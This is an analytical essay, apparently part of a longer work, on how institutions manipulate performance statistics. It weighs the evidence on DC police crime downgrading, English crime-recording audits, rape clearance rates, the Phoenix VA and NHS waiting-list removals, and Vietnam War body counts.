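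The two readings conflict less than their authors suggest. Commander A, who gave the majority some of its most damaging evidence, also told the committee that crime was "nowhere near where we were in 2023". Someone can consistently believe both that superiors pressed officers to downgrade offences and that the city became safer.

### Did the police misclassify reports?

The U.S. Attorney for the District, Jeanine Pirro, also investigated. She said in December 2025 that a significant number of reports had been misclassified, making crime look lower than it was, but that she would bring no charges, WTOP reports. The Democratic staff cite a leaked draft from her office that gives much smaller numbers for two offences. They say it identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten cases of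 aggravated assault that should have been. These numbers count against the claim that the police hid large numbers of armed assaults under those two offences. They do not cover thefts or burglaries recorded as unlawful entry.

The department's internal affairs investigators make broader allegations in a 554-page report. The department has not published the report, but NOTUS describes a copy in *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. The investigators accuse several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. They criticise Smith's treatment of her commanders but did not find that she personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. She has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the investigators linked 19 officers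 to the misconduct, and that some altered reports for dozens of crimes while others altered reports hundreds of times.

The Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring*, citing Washington City Paper, reports that a district commander is accused of reclassifying 390 thefts as taking property without right, a misdemeanour outside the nine categories. If that is true, one official could noticeably change a district's theft figures. But the effect on the trend depends on how many thefts the district had, when the changes were made and how many were wrong. A lawyer for one of the accused captains told Gathright and Davies, in *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*, that some managers had changed reports only to correct misclassifications, which she called a common practice. The edit log could test that defence by showing whether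 nearly all of an official's corrections lowered the published count.

In May 2026 the department proposed to dismiss 13 officials and put them on leave. AP reports that by 28 July, 11 were still on leave and two had left the department. Neither federal investigation had found grounds for criminal charges. The officers can contest the allegations in a disciplinary process that can take years, so the internal report still presents only one side.

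The inspector general published his findings on the same day. His staff interviewed 30 people, rode with patrols and reviewed records from 2015 to 2025. They found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the controls over crime reporting, including the closed review unit and the unread edit logs. About a third of the department's general orders were more than 20 years old, and some still assigned duties to the closed unit. The division responsible for identifying risks had never checked whether crime reports were accurate.

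The inspectors did not find that anyone had falsified figures on purpose, but they had not set out to test this, and their inspection excluded the accuracy of individual reports and of past data. Some of the people they interviewed nevertheless described supervisors who influenced classifications to match expected or desired crime trends. The inspection shows that officials could have changed the figures with little risk of discovery, but it does not estimate how often anyone did.

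The evidence makes it likely that officials wrongly downgraded some crimes, and more than a handful if the internal investigators are right. Nobody has published the share of reports that were wrongly classified in a random sample from each year, which would settle how much the downgrading mattered.

### Did crime fall?

Homicides are the best starting point, because a body is hard to hide and a medical examiner rather than a police commander determines the cause of death. The department recorded 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 126 in 2025, a fall of 54% in two years. Chance and medical care affect how many victims die, so homicides could fall somewhat even if shootings did not, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

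Hospital visits for firearm injuries include the people who survive, and hospital staff have no reason to care about a district's crime figures. Bowser wrote that these visits corroborate the fall in crime. The Democratic staff also cite them, along with gunshot detection and a survey of residents, but give no figures for any of the three. Hospital records miss shootings in which nobody is hit, the kind of incident that Commander A described. Microphones that detect gunfire could help count these, provided the city keeps them in the same places and they do not mistake too many fireworks for guns. None of these sources can check the figures for burglary or theft, where much of the alleged downgrading took place.

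The size of the fall is less certain. The crime analyst Jeff Asher pointed out in August 2025 that the department's public figures showed violent crime falling by 35% in 2024, while its figures in the FBI's data showed a fall of about 9%. The Democratic staff are correct that both series decline from a peak in 2023, but the two figures imply very different amounts of progress.

The FBI's total is higher because the FBI defines serious assault more broadly, but that does not by itself explain why its total fell more slowly. The assaults that only the FBI counts as serious must also have fallen more slowly than the others, or risen. Either violence really shifted towards those assaults or the police classified more incidents that way, and the totals alone do not show which. The FBI data also come largely from the department's own reports, so a crime that officers never recorded is missing from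 both totals.

Misclassification is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If violence had stayed at its 2023 level, the police would have had to remove about a third of the offences they would previously have published, and the 32% fall in homicides that year would have had to be a coincidence. It is much more likely that violent crime fell substantially and that downgrading exaggerated the fall by an unknown amount. The evidence on property crime is weaker.

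The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and is setting up a branch to audit reports, which it expects to be fully operational by the start of 2027. It refused one element, a comparison of emergency calls with crime reports, arguing that call operators do not classify offences under the D.C. Code and that officers at the scene often learn something different. The inspectors replied that they did not propose to treat every difference as an error, but wanted to catch incidents that never became reports or that the police had merged. In August 2025 a police supervisor who believed that three calls concerned one event told a dispatcher to log them under a single number. They were three separate burglaries, and the mistake came to light only because the dispatcher queried it. An audit limited to existing reports can detect a burglary recorded as a theft but will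 miss any that has no report.

### England and Wales

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which is independent of the police forces it examines, compared reports from the public with crime records in England and Wales, a check that Washington's police declined to make. It took a sample of reports in all 43 territorial forces, decided whether each should have led to a crime record, and then looked for one. *Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also checked 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and found 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 about rapes.

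This is a direct estimate of q, the share of reported crimes that the police record, and nobody has one for Washington. The estimate does not show how much of the shortfall came from corruption. The inspectors blamed much of it on poor supervision and officers' weak knowledge of the rules, although some officers told them that pressure to meet performance targets had distorted recording.

In late 2013 a serving London officer, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that police were downgrading and leaving out crimes. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the designation "National Statistics", its mark of quality, from police recorded crime. The national crime survey kept the designation. Its interviewers ask a large sample of people in private households what crimes they have experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police, so police recording doesn't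 affect the results. A year before the withdrawal, government statisticians had warned that recorded crime had been falling faster than the survey's estimate for comparable offences since about 2007, when a programme of outside audits ended. That timing suggests that recording got worse once outsiders stopped checking it.

After the 2014 report, the inspectorate examined forces repeatedly and published a grade for each. By the early 2020s it estimated that they were recording more than 90% of reported crime, up from about 80% in 2014. Recorded violence rose from roughly 630,000 offences in the year to March 2014 to more than 1.6 million five years later, while the survey's estimate of violence changed little.

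Better recording of reported crimes can explain only part of that increase. If the police had gone from recording 67% of reported violence to recording all of it, the count would have risen by about half, yet it more than doubled. Officials also widened the category, for example by adding malicious communications, and more victims may have come forward. Some kinds of violence may really have increased without showing up in the survey. It leaves out homicide and people who live on the streets or in institutions, and it includes too few victims of rare offences such as stabbings to measure them well. The survey was the better guide to the trend in common assaults, but police records were still the better source for homicide.

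The inspections improved the records considerably, but for several years they made comparisons over time harder, because each improvement in recording looked like a rise in crime. A politician could truthfully say that recorded violence had reached its highest level ever, even though the average person was no more likely than before to become a victim. Ten years later, the police figures had still not regained the designation.

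The inspections also encouraged over-recording, because a force graded badly for leaving crimes out had a reason to record doubtful incidents. Police chiefs came to complain that officers were spending their time logging trivial disputes as crimes. In response, the Home Office relaxed some of the recording rules in 2023, which interrupted the data series again. An inspectorate can limit over-recording by looking for wrongly recorded crimes as thoroughly as for missing ones. Washington's new branch will face a different difficulty, because it belongs to the office of the police chief, who answers to the mayor for the crime figures.

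## Closing cases without resolving them

An organisation can improve its figures by closing cases it has not resolved. An official may close a criminal case or remove a patient from a waiting list after deciding that there is nothing more to do, but most people assume that detectives caught someone or that a doctor treated the patient. Organisations can also leave difficult cases unrecorded until they have resolved them, which keeps the failures out of the denominator.

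Suppose people bring N cases to an organisation. It solves S of them, closes X in some other way, and strikes out U or never opens them. Then

closure rate = (S + X) / (N − U)

The table shows how a police force with 100 reported burglaries could raise its rate from 30% to 40%.

| What the police do | Reports | Kept off the books | Solved | Closed another way | Closure rate | Actually unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
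| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 70 |
| Solve more | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 60 |
| Reclassify more | 100 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 70 |
| Open fewer | 100 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 40% | 70 |

A police force that has cleared 30 of 100 recorded cases can raise its clearance rate to 40% by reclassifying ten unsolved cases as cleared or by keeping 25 unsolved cases off the books. The difference shrinks as the rate rises. To go from 80% to 90%, the force could reclassify ten cases or keep eleven off the books. A force that solves few crimes therefore gains much more per case by reclassifying.

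### Police clearances

American police call a closed case "cleared", which usually means they have arrested and charged someone and handed the case to a court. FBI rules also allow clearance "by exceptional means", without an arrest. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Rape Clearance Rates*, the police must have identified the offender, have enough evidence to charge him, know exactly where he is, and be unable to proceed for a reason outside their control, such as the suspect's death. In rape cases, the usual reasons are that the victim does not want to continue or that the prosecutor declines the case.

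The category of exceptional clearances is reasonable in itself. Police who identify a murderer after his suicide have solved the murder, and a victim may have good reasons to avoid a trial. But more than 60% of the agencies reporting to the FBI at the time used an older system that did not separate exceptional clearances from arrests, and officials often presented the combined figure to the public as the share of crimes solved.

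In 2018 ProPublica, the broadcaster Newsy and the investigative outlet Reveal published an analysis of more than 70,000 rape cases. They requested records from all 103 American law enforcement agencies that serve at least 300,000 people, and obtained nearly 70 sets of data. Nearly half of the agencies that supplied records had cleared more rapes by exceptional means than by arrest in 2016. Baltimore County reported clearing 70% of its rape cases but made arrests in only about 30%. East Bay Express' *Why Do Oakland Police Dismiss So Many Rape Cases?* reports that Oakland cleared 60% of its 341 cases, with 13% of all cases leading to an arrest and 47% cleared by exceptional means.

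These figures show that the published rate was misleading, but someone has to read the files to find out whether the police broke the FBI's rules. In one Baltimore County case, a detective from a neighbouring force had spent almost a year gathering evidence about a man's alleged abuse of a 13-year-old girl. The county police took over, did not interview the suspect, and recorded an exceptional clearance after the girl's mother stopped answering their messages. The department later told the reporters that it had never had enough evidence for an arrest. If so, it should have suspended the investigation or left it open, and neither would have counted as a clearance.

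Sergeant Elizabeth Donegan supervised the sex crimes unit in Austin, Texas, for nine years. She said that a commander twice told her to recode suspended cases because the city was below the national average for exceptional clearances, and that she refused. She was moved out of the unit in 2011, and the next year the share of rapes cleared exceptionally rose by more than half. The department said it had previously been wrong to record such cases as suspended, which would also explain the rise.

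State auditors later read the files of 95 exceptional clearances from three months of 2017. According to ProPublica, their preliminary findings were that 30 cases failed the FBI's criteria and 29 were properly classified. Community Impact (2019) reports that the full audit found the police had misclassified or wrongly cleared most of the 95. The auditors had picked months with unusually many clearances, so the error rate may have been lower in the rest of the year. Austin's police chief, Brian Manley, replied that the department's coding was at fault, not its investigations. In 2017 he had told the city council that "clearance rates show the effectiveness of the work we're doing". Even if he was right about the coding, a rate that rises when officers enter a different code cannot show how effective their work is.

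Police can also reduce the denominator by declaring a report "unfounded", meaning false or baseless. The FBI subtracts these reports before it calculates the clearance rate. If a force receives 100 reports and makes 30 arrests, declaring 40 of the others unfounded raises its rate from 30% to 50%. Prince William County in Virginia declared nearly 40% of its rape reports unfounded in 2016. The FBI's newer reporting system showed none of these because it does not track such decisions. After the reporters asked about this, the county reviewed 39 of its decisions from 2017 and concluded that more than 10% were wrong. Law professor Corey Rayburn Yung told them that rape figures are especially easy to manipulate because they lack the outside checks available for murder and robbery.

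Campbell described older versions of both methods in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, drawing on sociologist Jerome Skolnick's 1966 study of police work. Some police did not record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the case. A force that recorded only solved cases would have a clearance rate of 100%.

Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Each additional confession let the police clear another case and gave them more reason to be lenient. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars had not committed all the crimes they admitted. Every false confession adds a false entry to the count of solved crimes and gives the police a reason to stop looking for the real burglar.

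### Patients missing from the waiting list

In 2014 a retired doctor, Sam Foote, alleged that the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, was using a secret list to hide long waits and that as many as 40 patients had died while waiting. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days, and waiting times counted towards managers' awards and salary increases.

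The department's inspector general checked the first primary care appointments of 226 veterans. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, with 43% waiting more than two weeks. The inspectors found an average wait of 115 days, with 84% waiting more than two weeks. One method of understating waits was to find the next free appointment and enter its date as the day the patient wanted to come, which made the recorded wait zero.

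Other patients never got onto the official list. In May 2014 that list held about 1,400 veterans, and the inspectors found another 1,700 who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on it. The list therefore included only about 45% of the veterans who were waiting. By August the inspectors had found more than 3,500 veterans missing from the official list, many of them on unofficial lists. They also identified 28 patients who had clinically significant delays in care because of access or scheduling problems. Six of them had died, but the inspectors could not conclusively say that the delays had caused their deaths.

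From 2001 the government rated hospitals and ambulance services in England largely on whether they met targets, published the ratings and threatened to dismiss the managers of those that did worst. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes ambulance services that "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes, and emergency departments that left patients waiting in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. Official data showed 96% of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, while a survey of patients put the figure at 77%. Auditors also found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients.

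A hospital could also meet a target and report its figures accurately, but at other patients' expense. An eye hospital in Bristol shortened waits for first appointments by postponing follow-up visits, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported performance had improved dramatically, but thought nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because the government did not systematically audit the data.

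### Did English patients wait less?

Scotland had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the English regime, so economists could use it to estimate what would have happened in England without the targets. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared changes in the share of patients with long waits in the two countries, which removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference varied. The health economics research organisation OHE (2016) puts the improvement at six or seven percentage points for waits of more than six months.

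The hospitals supplied the waiting figures, so manipulation could explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it. About a million people were waiting for admission to English hospitals at the start of the decade, so removing six or seven percentage points by false recording would have required altering around 60,000 to 70,000 records. That is more than ten times as many as the auditors found at the nine trusts. The auditors did not examine every hospital in that detail, but manipulation on such a scale would have been hard to miss.

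Propper and Sutton report in *Do Waiting time targets work?* that shorter waits fell along with the longest ones, so hospitals do not seem to have shortened the longest waits by making everyone else wait longer. A follow-up study found no worsening in deaths or readmissions, which suggests that hospitals were not rushing patients through or discharging them too soon. These findings do not rule out harm like that in Bristol, because a few dozen patients with damaged eyesight would not show up in national death rates.

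English hospitals seem to have improved partly because their targets were achievable. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes how the government reduced the maximum wait in steps, from 18 months in 2000 to 15 in 2002, 12 in 2003, nine in 2004 and six in 2005, before setting a limit of 18 weeks in 2008. The health budget was growing quickly, so managers could pay for more operations. Phoenix, by contrast, had to offer appointments within 14 days when its patients were waiting an average of 115 days. In the model of effort and manipulation, its staff could not increase their effort any further, so more pressure could only increase manipulation.

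### Removals from the English list in 2025 and 2026

England's waiting list for planned hospital care reached a record 7.77 million in September 2023 and fell to 7.25 million by the end of January 2026. The list counts pathways, and one patient can be on several. A pathway runs from a referral to the start of treatment or another decision that ends the wait. The government cited the fall as proof that its reforms were working.

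Hospitals report how many pathways begin and how many they complete. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis by Watson and Fisher (2025) for the Nuffield Trust think tank, found that hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. On those figures the waiting list should have grown, but it shrank by nearly 30,000 that month. The difference is "unreported removals", pathways that leave the list without being counted as completed. These averaged about 245,000 a month over the two years to March 2025.

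Some removals from waiting lists come from validation, in which staff check whether people still belong on the list. They find patients who have died, have paid for private treatment or appear twice. In spring 2025 the health service ran a validation "sprint", which ministers estimated removed about 250,000 more pathways than hospitals had in the same weeks of the previous year. In *Surgery* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Karin Smyth confirmed that hospitals received £33 for each "clock stop", the official end of a wait, above an agreed baseline. An opinion piece in New Statesman (2025) objected that the government had also lifted a cap that had limited such payments to 5% of a hospital trust's list.

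A letter from the opposition's health spokesman, Stuart Andrew (2026), collects ministers' answers on validation. The health service spent £32.5 million on validation payments in the year to March 2026, which would pay for about 986,000 clock stops at £33 each. Yet the health department told Parliament that it did not centrally hold the number of pathways removed through validation.

NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) defends the removals by pointing out that they are not new, having made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. Many are ordinary completions that hospitals recorded too late for the monthly deadline. Where hospitals gave a reason, 49% of unreported removals in 2025 were because the patient had started treatment, compared with 50% of reported completions. At least 73% involved some hospital activity, compared with at least 87% of reported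 completions. An accurate list also helps hospitals avoid offering appointments to people who will not come.

The evidence on reasons for removal is thin, because it covers 113,000 records out of roughly three million unreported removals a year, and hospitals that record a reason may also be more careful about whom they remove. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports another official defence, the health department's statement that more than 85% of removals result from direct care. The evidence weakens this defence too, because the figure seems to count every reported completion as care, including patients who died waiting, declined treatment or missed an appointment. Specialists' decisions that a patient needs no treatment account for 29% of reported completions. These decisions are arguably care, but many people will think of operations when a politician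 says the list is falling because of care.

Critics object most strongly to the incentive. A hospital earns the same £33 whether the patient has recovered or failed to answer a letter. *The NHS's Waiting List Purge*, by Trust the Evidence, quotes one such letter, which warns patients that they may come off the list "following clinical review" if they do not respond. Patients who are very ill, have moved or struggle to read may be among the least likely to reply. National guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the GP, and the hospital must write to both the patient and the GP. Ministers have not published figures on how often hospitals comply.

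How much of the fall came from removals depends on the comparison. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* calculated that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 if unreported removals had stayed at their level under the previous government, which would attribute two-thirds of the fall to removals. The health department said hospitals were completing over 55,000 more pathways a month than before, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500. Removals make up a fifth of the additional departures in the department's figures.

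Both comparisons could be correct. Suppose referrals had risen by 50,000 a month. The 55,000 extra completions would have offset that rise and reduced the list by 5,000, while the 13,500 extra removals would have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net change. The department's comparison better shows how much more work hospitals did, while Sky's better explains why the headline number fell.

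Over shorter periods, removals can determine how much the waiting list falls. The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* reports that the list fell by about 90,000 in November 2025, which the health secretary called the second biggest monthly drop in 15 years. Unreported removals rose from about 264,000 in October to 346,300 in November. If they had stayed at October's level, the list would have barely changed.

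Removals can also help meet a waiting-time target. The government wanted 65% of patients on the list to have waited less than 18 weeks by March 2026, up from 62% in November 2025. Hospitals could have closed the gap without treating anyone, by removing roughly 340,000 patients who had waited longer than that, though nobody has shown that they did. When hospitals met the target, the Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) credited a last-minute push by staff and £120 million of extra money, and noted that 70% of the progress since April 2025 had come in the final two months. Progress stalled in April 2026, and the list began to grow again.

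The NHS waiting list had reached 7.37 million by the end of August, according to LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels*. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* reports that almost 66% of patients on the list in September had been waiting less than 18 weeks, the highest share for five years. A list can grow even while hospitals treat patients faster, because more people ask for help, and it can shrink while patients who need surgery go untreated.

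Judging whether the service has improved requires knowing how long patients wait between asking for care and receiving it, and what happens to those who leave without treatment. Propper and her colleagues compared waits with those in another country, and the Phoenix inspectors reconstructed waits from individual appointments. For England's recent removals, information about what happened to untreated patients is still missing. The Office for Statistics Regulation told Andrew in 2026 that the waiting list figures met its professional standards but did not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or identify patients who later had to rejoin the list.

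## Body counts and the creation of events to be counted

An army that wants to report more enemy dead has to add to the count, unlike a police force that lowers its robbery figures by leaving some robberies out. An officer can report deaths that never happened, or report a farmer who died in crossfire as a guerrilla. He can also order an attack solely to produce bodies. In the worst case, soldiers murder a civilian to report him as an enemy.

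Invented deaths and relabelled civilians are both false entries, F in the identity C = rN + F. A pointless attack on enemy soldiers raises N instead, so the count can still be accurate. An inspector who asks to see the bodies will catch the invented deaths, but he will find the bodies of the farmer and the murdered civilian, perhaps with rifles beside them. To detect those false entries, he has to find out who the dead were and how they died.

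Rewards can also create harmless events. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a history of the statistics of the Vietnam War, cites a South Vietnamese naval officer whose coastal patrols were supposed to intercept weapons. In 1964 his American advisers began judging the patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched. The crews moved away from places where they were more likely to meet guerrillas and into waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly. The searches were real, but the move left the patrols in a worse position to intercept weapons.

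### Why the Army counted enemy dead

In the Second World War, generals could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts this with South Vietnam, where American ground troops arrived in force in 1965 to fight the North Vietnamese Army and the southern guerrillas known as the Viet Cong. The war had no front line, and holding ground did not show that either side was winning. Washington never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so commanders relied heavily on attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them.

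General William Westmoreland led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, his civilian superiors gave him several goals, including making the rural population more secure and inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later explained that they needed the body count to tell whether losses had reached that rate.

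Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, counts more than 180 measures at headquarters and argues that Westmoreland relied on the body count less than people often claim. Daddis also rejects the idea that the Army used only the body count, but he finds that figures on enemy dead mattered most in 1966. A battalion commander had few numbers to show for a year's work on pacification, the effort to secure the villages and win their support for the government.

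### From the patrol to Saigon

MACV's rule for a confirmed kill required an actual count of bodies. The count included "males of fighting age" and anyone else, male or female, known to have carried arms. An unarmed 25-year-old farmer killed in a battle therefore met the rule, so soldiers could falsely count him as an enemy without breaking it.

A patrol radioed its body count to its superiors, who passed it up the chain of command to Saigon. The rules excluded probable kills, but Daddis found that estimates soon became indistinguishable from physical counts in MACV's records. Soldiers rarely marked the corpses they had counted, so another unit could count them again. Heavy shelling might leave no whole bodies to count, and officers sometimes accepted canteens instead.

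Headquarters often demanded a body count before troops could count the dead. When a siege of the Special Forces camp at Pleiku ended in late 1965, MACV's chief of staff wanted a count for a briefing. The camp's commander, Major Charles Beckwith, objected that his men had not yet been outside the camp's perimeter. By the time he reported 40 enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had announced a figure five times as large. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled being told over the radio to make up a body count when he said he did not know it. Eventually he would say 250 to end the conversation.

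MACV then used the count to estimate total enemy losses. For every 100 known dead it added 28 men, and by 1967 it added 35, to allow for those who would die of wounds or be permanently disabled. This adjustment was a reasonable response to a low recording rate, but it also multiplied false entries, so at the 1967 rate 100 invented deaths became 135 enemy losses.

### What a high count did for an officer

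Army officers usually commanded a unit in the field for six or twelve months. As Askonas points out, this was too little time to build up a district's government or win its people's trust, but enough to chase the enemy and report results. In October 1966 McNamara visited a division and showed displeasure that its body count was lower than another's. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which assessed military programmes for McNamara, observed that officers faced no penalty for overstating enemy losses, while those who reported low figures could face awkward questions about why so many Americans had died for so little.

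Brigadier General Douglas Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, told a story about a senior general and a colonel who commanded a brigade and hoped for promotion. According to Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), the colonel said that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find.

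Even an officer whose superior did not press him for body counts could start to judge himself by them. Colonel Donald Siebert of the 9th Infantry Division said his commander put no undue emphasis on body counts, but when his brigade's count stayed low, he asked himself whether his tactics were too cautious or his military intelligence was poor. He reviewed his operations and concluded that his battalions were protecting the area as intended and that the enemy was avoiding them. If he had trusted the count more than his review, he might have changed tactics that were working.

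The rewards reached ordinary soldiers as well. The 25th Infantry Division ran a "Best of the Pack" contest in which a platoon earned ten points for each "possible" body, 100 for a captured heavy weapon that needed a crew and 200 for a tactical radio. It lost 500 points for each of its own men killed, as many as it earned for 50 possible bodies. Bodies earned the fewest points, but they were the easiest to claim without proof.

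General Frederick Weyand commanded the same division for part of the war. He said that he did not know its body count or much care about it, according to Ricks, the author of a history of American generalship. Commanders of Weyand's rank or higher, at least, could evidently resist the pressure. The contest may have taken place under a different commander.

### How much did officers inflate the count?

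In 1974 Kinnard, by then a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam. According to Jones, of the US Army War College, 64% completed it, and 61% of those chose the answer that body counts were "often inflated". Many later accounts say that 61% called the counts "grossly exaggerated". That wording may have come from Kinnard himself, since his obituary quotes him using it in an interview with the Washington Post.

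A general who thought that half of all reports were 10% too high could honestly answer "often inflated", but he probably would not call that gross exaggeration. The survey therefore shows that most respondents thought inflation was common, but it does not measure how large the inflation was. About 68 generals gave this answer. Even if every general who did not reply trusted the counts, those 68 would still be 39% of everyone Kinnard wrote to.

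Some respondents added comments harsher than the multiple-choice answer. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one who wrote that many commanders made false reports to avoid losing their commands. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to collect bodies. He was describing fighting that had no good reason but produced a real count, so checking the reports would not have exposed the problem.

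Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy* cites a 1970 Army study in which young officers said that superiors gave them quotas and sent them back to recount until the count was high enough. Neither this study nor Kinnard's shows how many deaths officers added to the counts.

The Systems Analysis office estimated that enemy deaths were 29% below MACV's figure for 1966 and 34% below its figure for 1967. If these estimates were right, MACV's figures were about 41% and 52% too high. The analysts could not tell how much of the gap came from double counting, dishonest reports or civilians counted as enemy dead.

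In *America in Vietnam* (1978), the historian Guenter Lewy roughly estimated how many civilians had been counted as enemy dead. He began with an official total of about 950,000 enemy dead for 1965 to 1974, subtracted 30% to correct for inflated counts, and assumed that a third of the remaining 666,000 were civilians, which left about 444,000 soldiers and guerrillas. Both fractions are guesses, since nobody had identified a random sample of the dead, and changing either by a few percentage points changes the result by tens of thousands.

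### Operation Speedy Express

Between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region south of Saigon. Major General Julian Ewell, who commanded the division for most of that time, was enthusiastic about body counts. Askonas reports that the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 prisoners but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead.

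*The War in Numbers* describes the figures for captured weapons as much more reliable than those for enemy losses. A soldier can report a made-up death over the radio, but he has to hand in a captured rifle. A low number of weapons relative to the body count might mean that the division invented deaths, killed unarmed people, or failed to recover the weapons of real guerrillas.

The division gave the last explanation, saying that it had killed many of the enemy at night or from aircraft and that many guerrillas did not carry a weapon of their own. Both points are plausible, but the first also makes the count less reliable, because soldiers who could not reach a body to pick up a rifle could seldom have checked that the dead man was a guerrilla.

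In 1972, an internal review by the Army's inspector general found a fairly solid case for 5,000 to 7,000 civilian deaths in the operation. If the division counted all of them as enemy, they would make up 46% to 64% of its total. Some probably never entered the count, so the true share may be lower. The estimate makes it likely that the division killed many civilians, and that difficulty in collecting weapons was not the only reason they were missing.

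American officials in charge of pacification were furious because they thought the division's methods had undone years of work in the villages. The Army promoted Ewell and gave him a larger command.

### The defence of the totals

*The War in Numbers* accepts that false reports were common, but argues that the national total may have stayed close to the truth even if officers badly inflated individual reports. According to the chapter, American and South Vietnamese troops could not have seen even half of the communist dead. They fired enormous quantities of shells and bombs into places that nobody inspected afterwards, disease killed others, and communist units often carried away their dead. The chapter concludes that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones, and may have exceeded them.

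The Americans counted far fewer enemy deaths (rN) than occurred (N), but false entries (F) made up the difference. If 1,000 enemy soldiers died and the Americans counted 450 of them, 550 false entries would bring the total to 1,000.

The best evidence that American body counts in Vietnam were not greatly inflated comes from the communist side. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers died by hostile action from 1965 to 1972, while the Vietnamese government has since reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing during the war. Askonas uses what historians now know about North Vietnamese losses to argue that American estimates were wrong by no more than 15% or 20%. Daddis also mentions several detailed studies according to which the body counts were, if anything, too low.

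A veteran's account, *Myth body counts were falsified*, disputes that the individual reports were false. He writes that in the units he served with, a senior officer had to verify every report, and that his crew more than once hauled corpses on their tanks so that an officer could see them. Practice varied between units, and his may well have been strict. But an officer inspecting a corpse could more easily confirm that someone had died than that the person had been a guerrilla.

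The comparison with Hanoi's figure is only a rough check, because the Vietnamese total covers a longer period than the American one, may include deaths from disease, and is rounded to the nearest hundred thousand. *The War in Numbers* says only that the two totals are not obviously inconsistent. The defenders also disagree about the effect of bombing and artillery. Askonas says that these produced the largest share of the counted dead and that officers assessed them conservatively, whereas *The War in Numbers* uses them to account for many of the uncounted deaths. Still, if Hanoi's total is even approximately right, Lewy's 444,000 is probably much too low.

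The national total could therefore have been fairly accurate, but the count would still have been an unreliable way to judge officers. Suppose one brigade kills 100 enemy soldiers, finds 50 of the bodies and invents ten more, while another kills 40, finds 20 and invents 60. Their reports of 60 and 80 add up to 140, the number who died. Promoting the commander who reported more would reward the one whose brigade killed fewer enemies and invented more bodies.

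### The crossover point

Westmoreland hoped to reach what American officials called the crossover point, at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. In theory, its forces would then shrink until they were too weak to fight or their leaders gave up.

This led to optimistic forecasts. At the end of 1966, MACV's intelligence chief expected attrition to show decisive results by the middle of 1967. In April 1967, Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that the war had reached the crossover point the previous month in all but the two northernmost provinces. In a speech in Washington that November, he said the end was beginning to come into view and that American troops might start to withdraw within two years.

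Even a fairly good count was a poor basis for such forecasts, because they depended on the small difference between two large numbers, enemy losses and additions. In an invented example, the enemy has 250,000 men and adds 8,000 a month. MACV reports 9,000 enemy losses a month, so the force seems to be shrinking by 1,000 a month. But if that report is 15% too high, an error Askonas considers modest, the enemy is really losing about 7,800 a month and still growing.

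There was also pressure to keep the figures for enemy strength down. *The War in Numbers* reports that by the summer of 1967 even the lowest estimates intelligence analysts could justify implied a total well over 400,000, while the official figure was 297,000. Westmoreland and his deputy feared the press's reaction to an increase and suggested leaving out the part-time militias. Although the enemy had not become any weaker, the October total was about 20% lower than September's because it omitted both the militias and the communists' political organisation.

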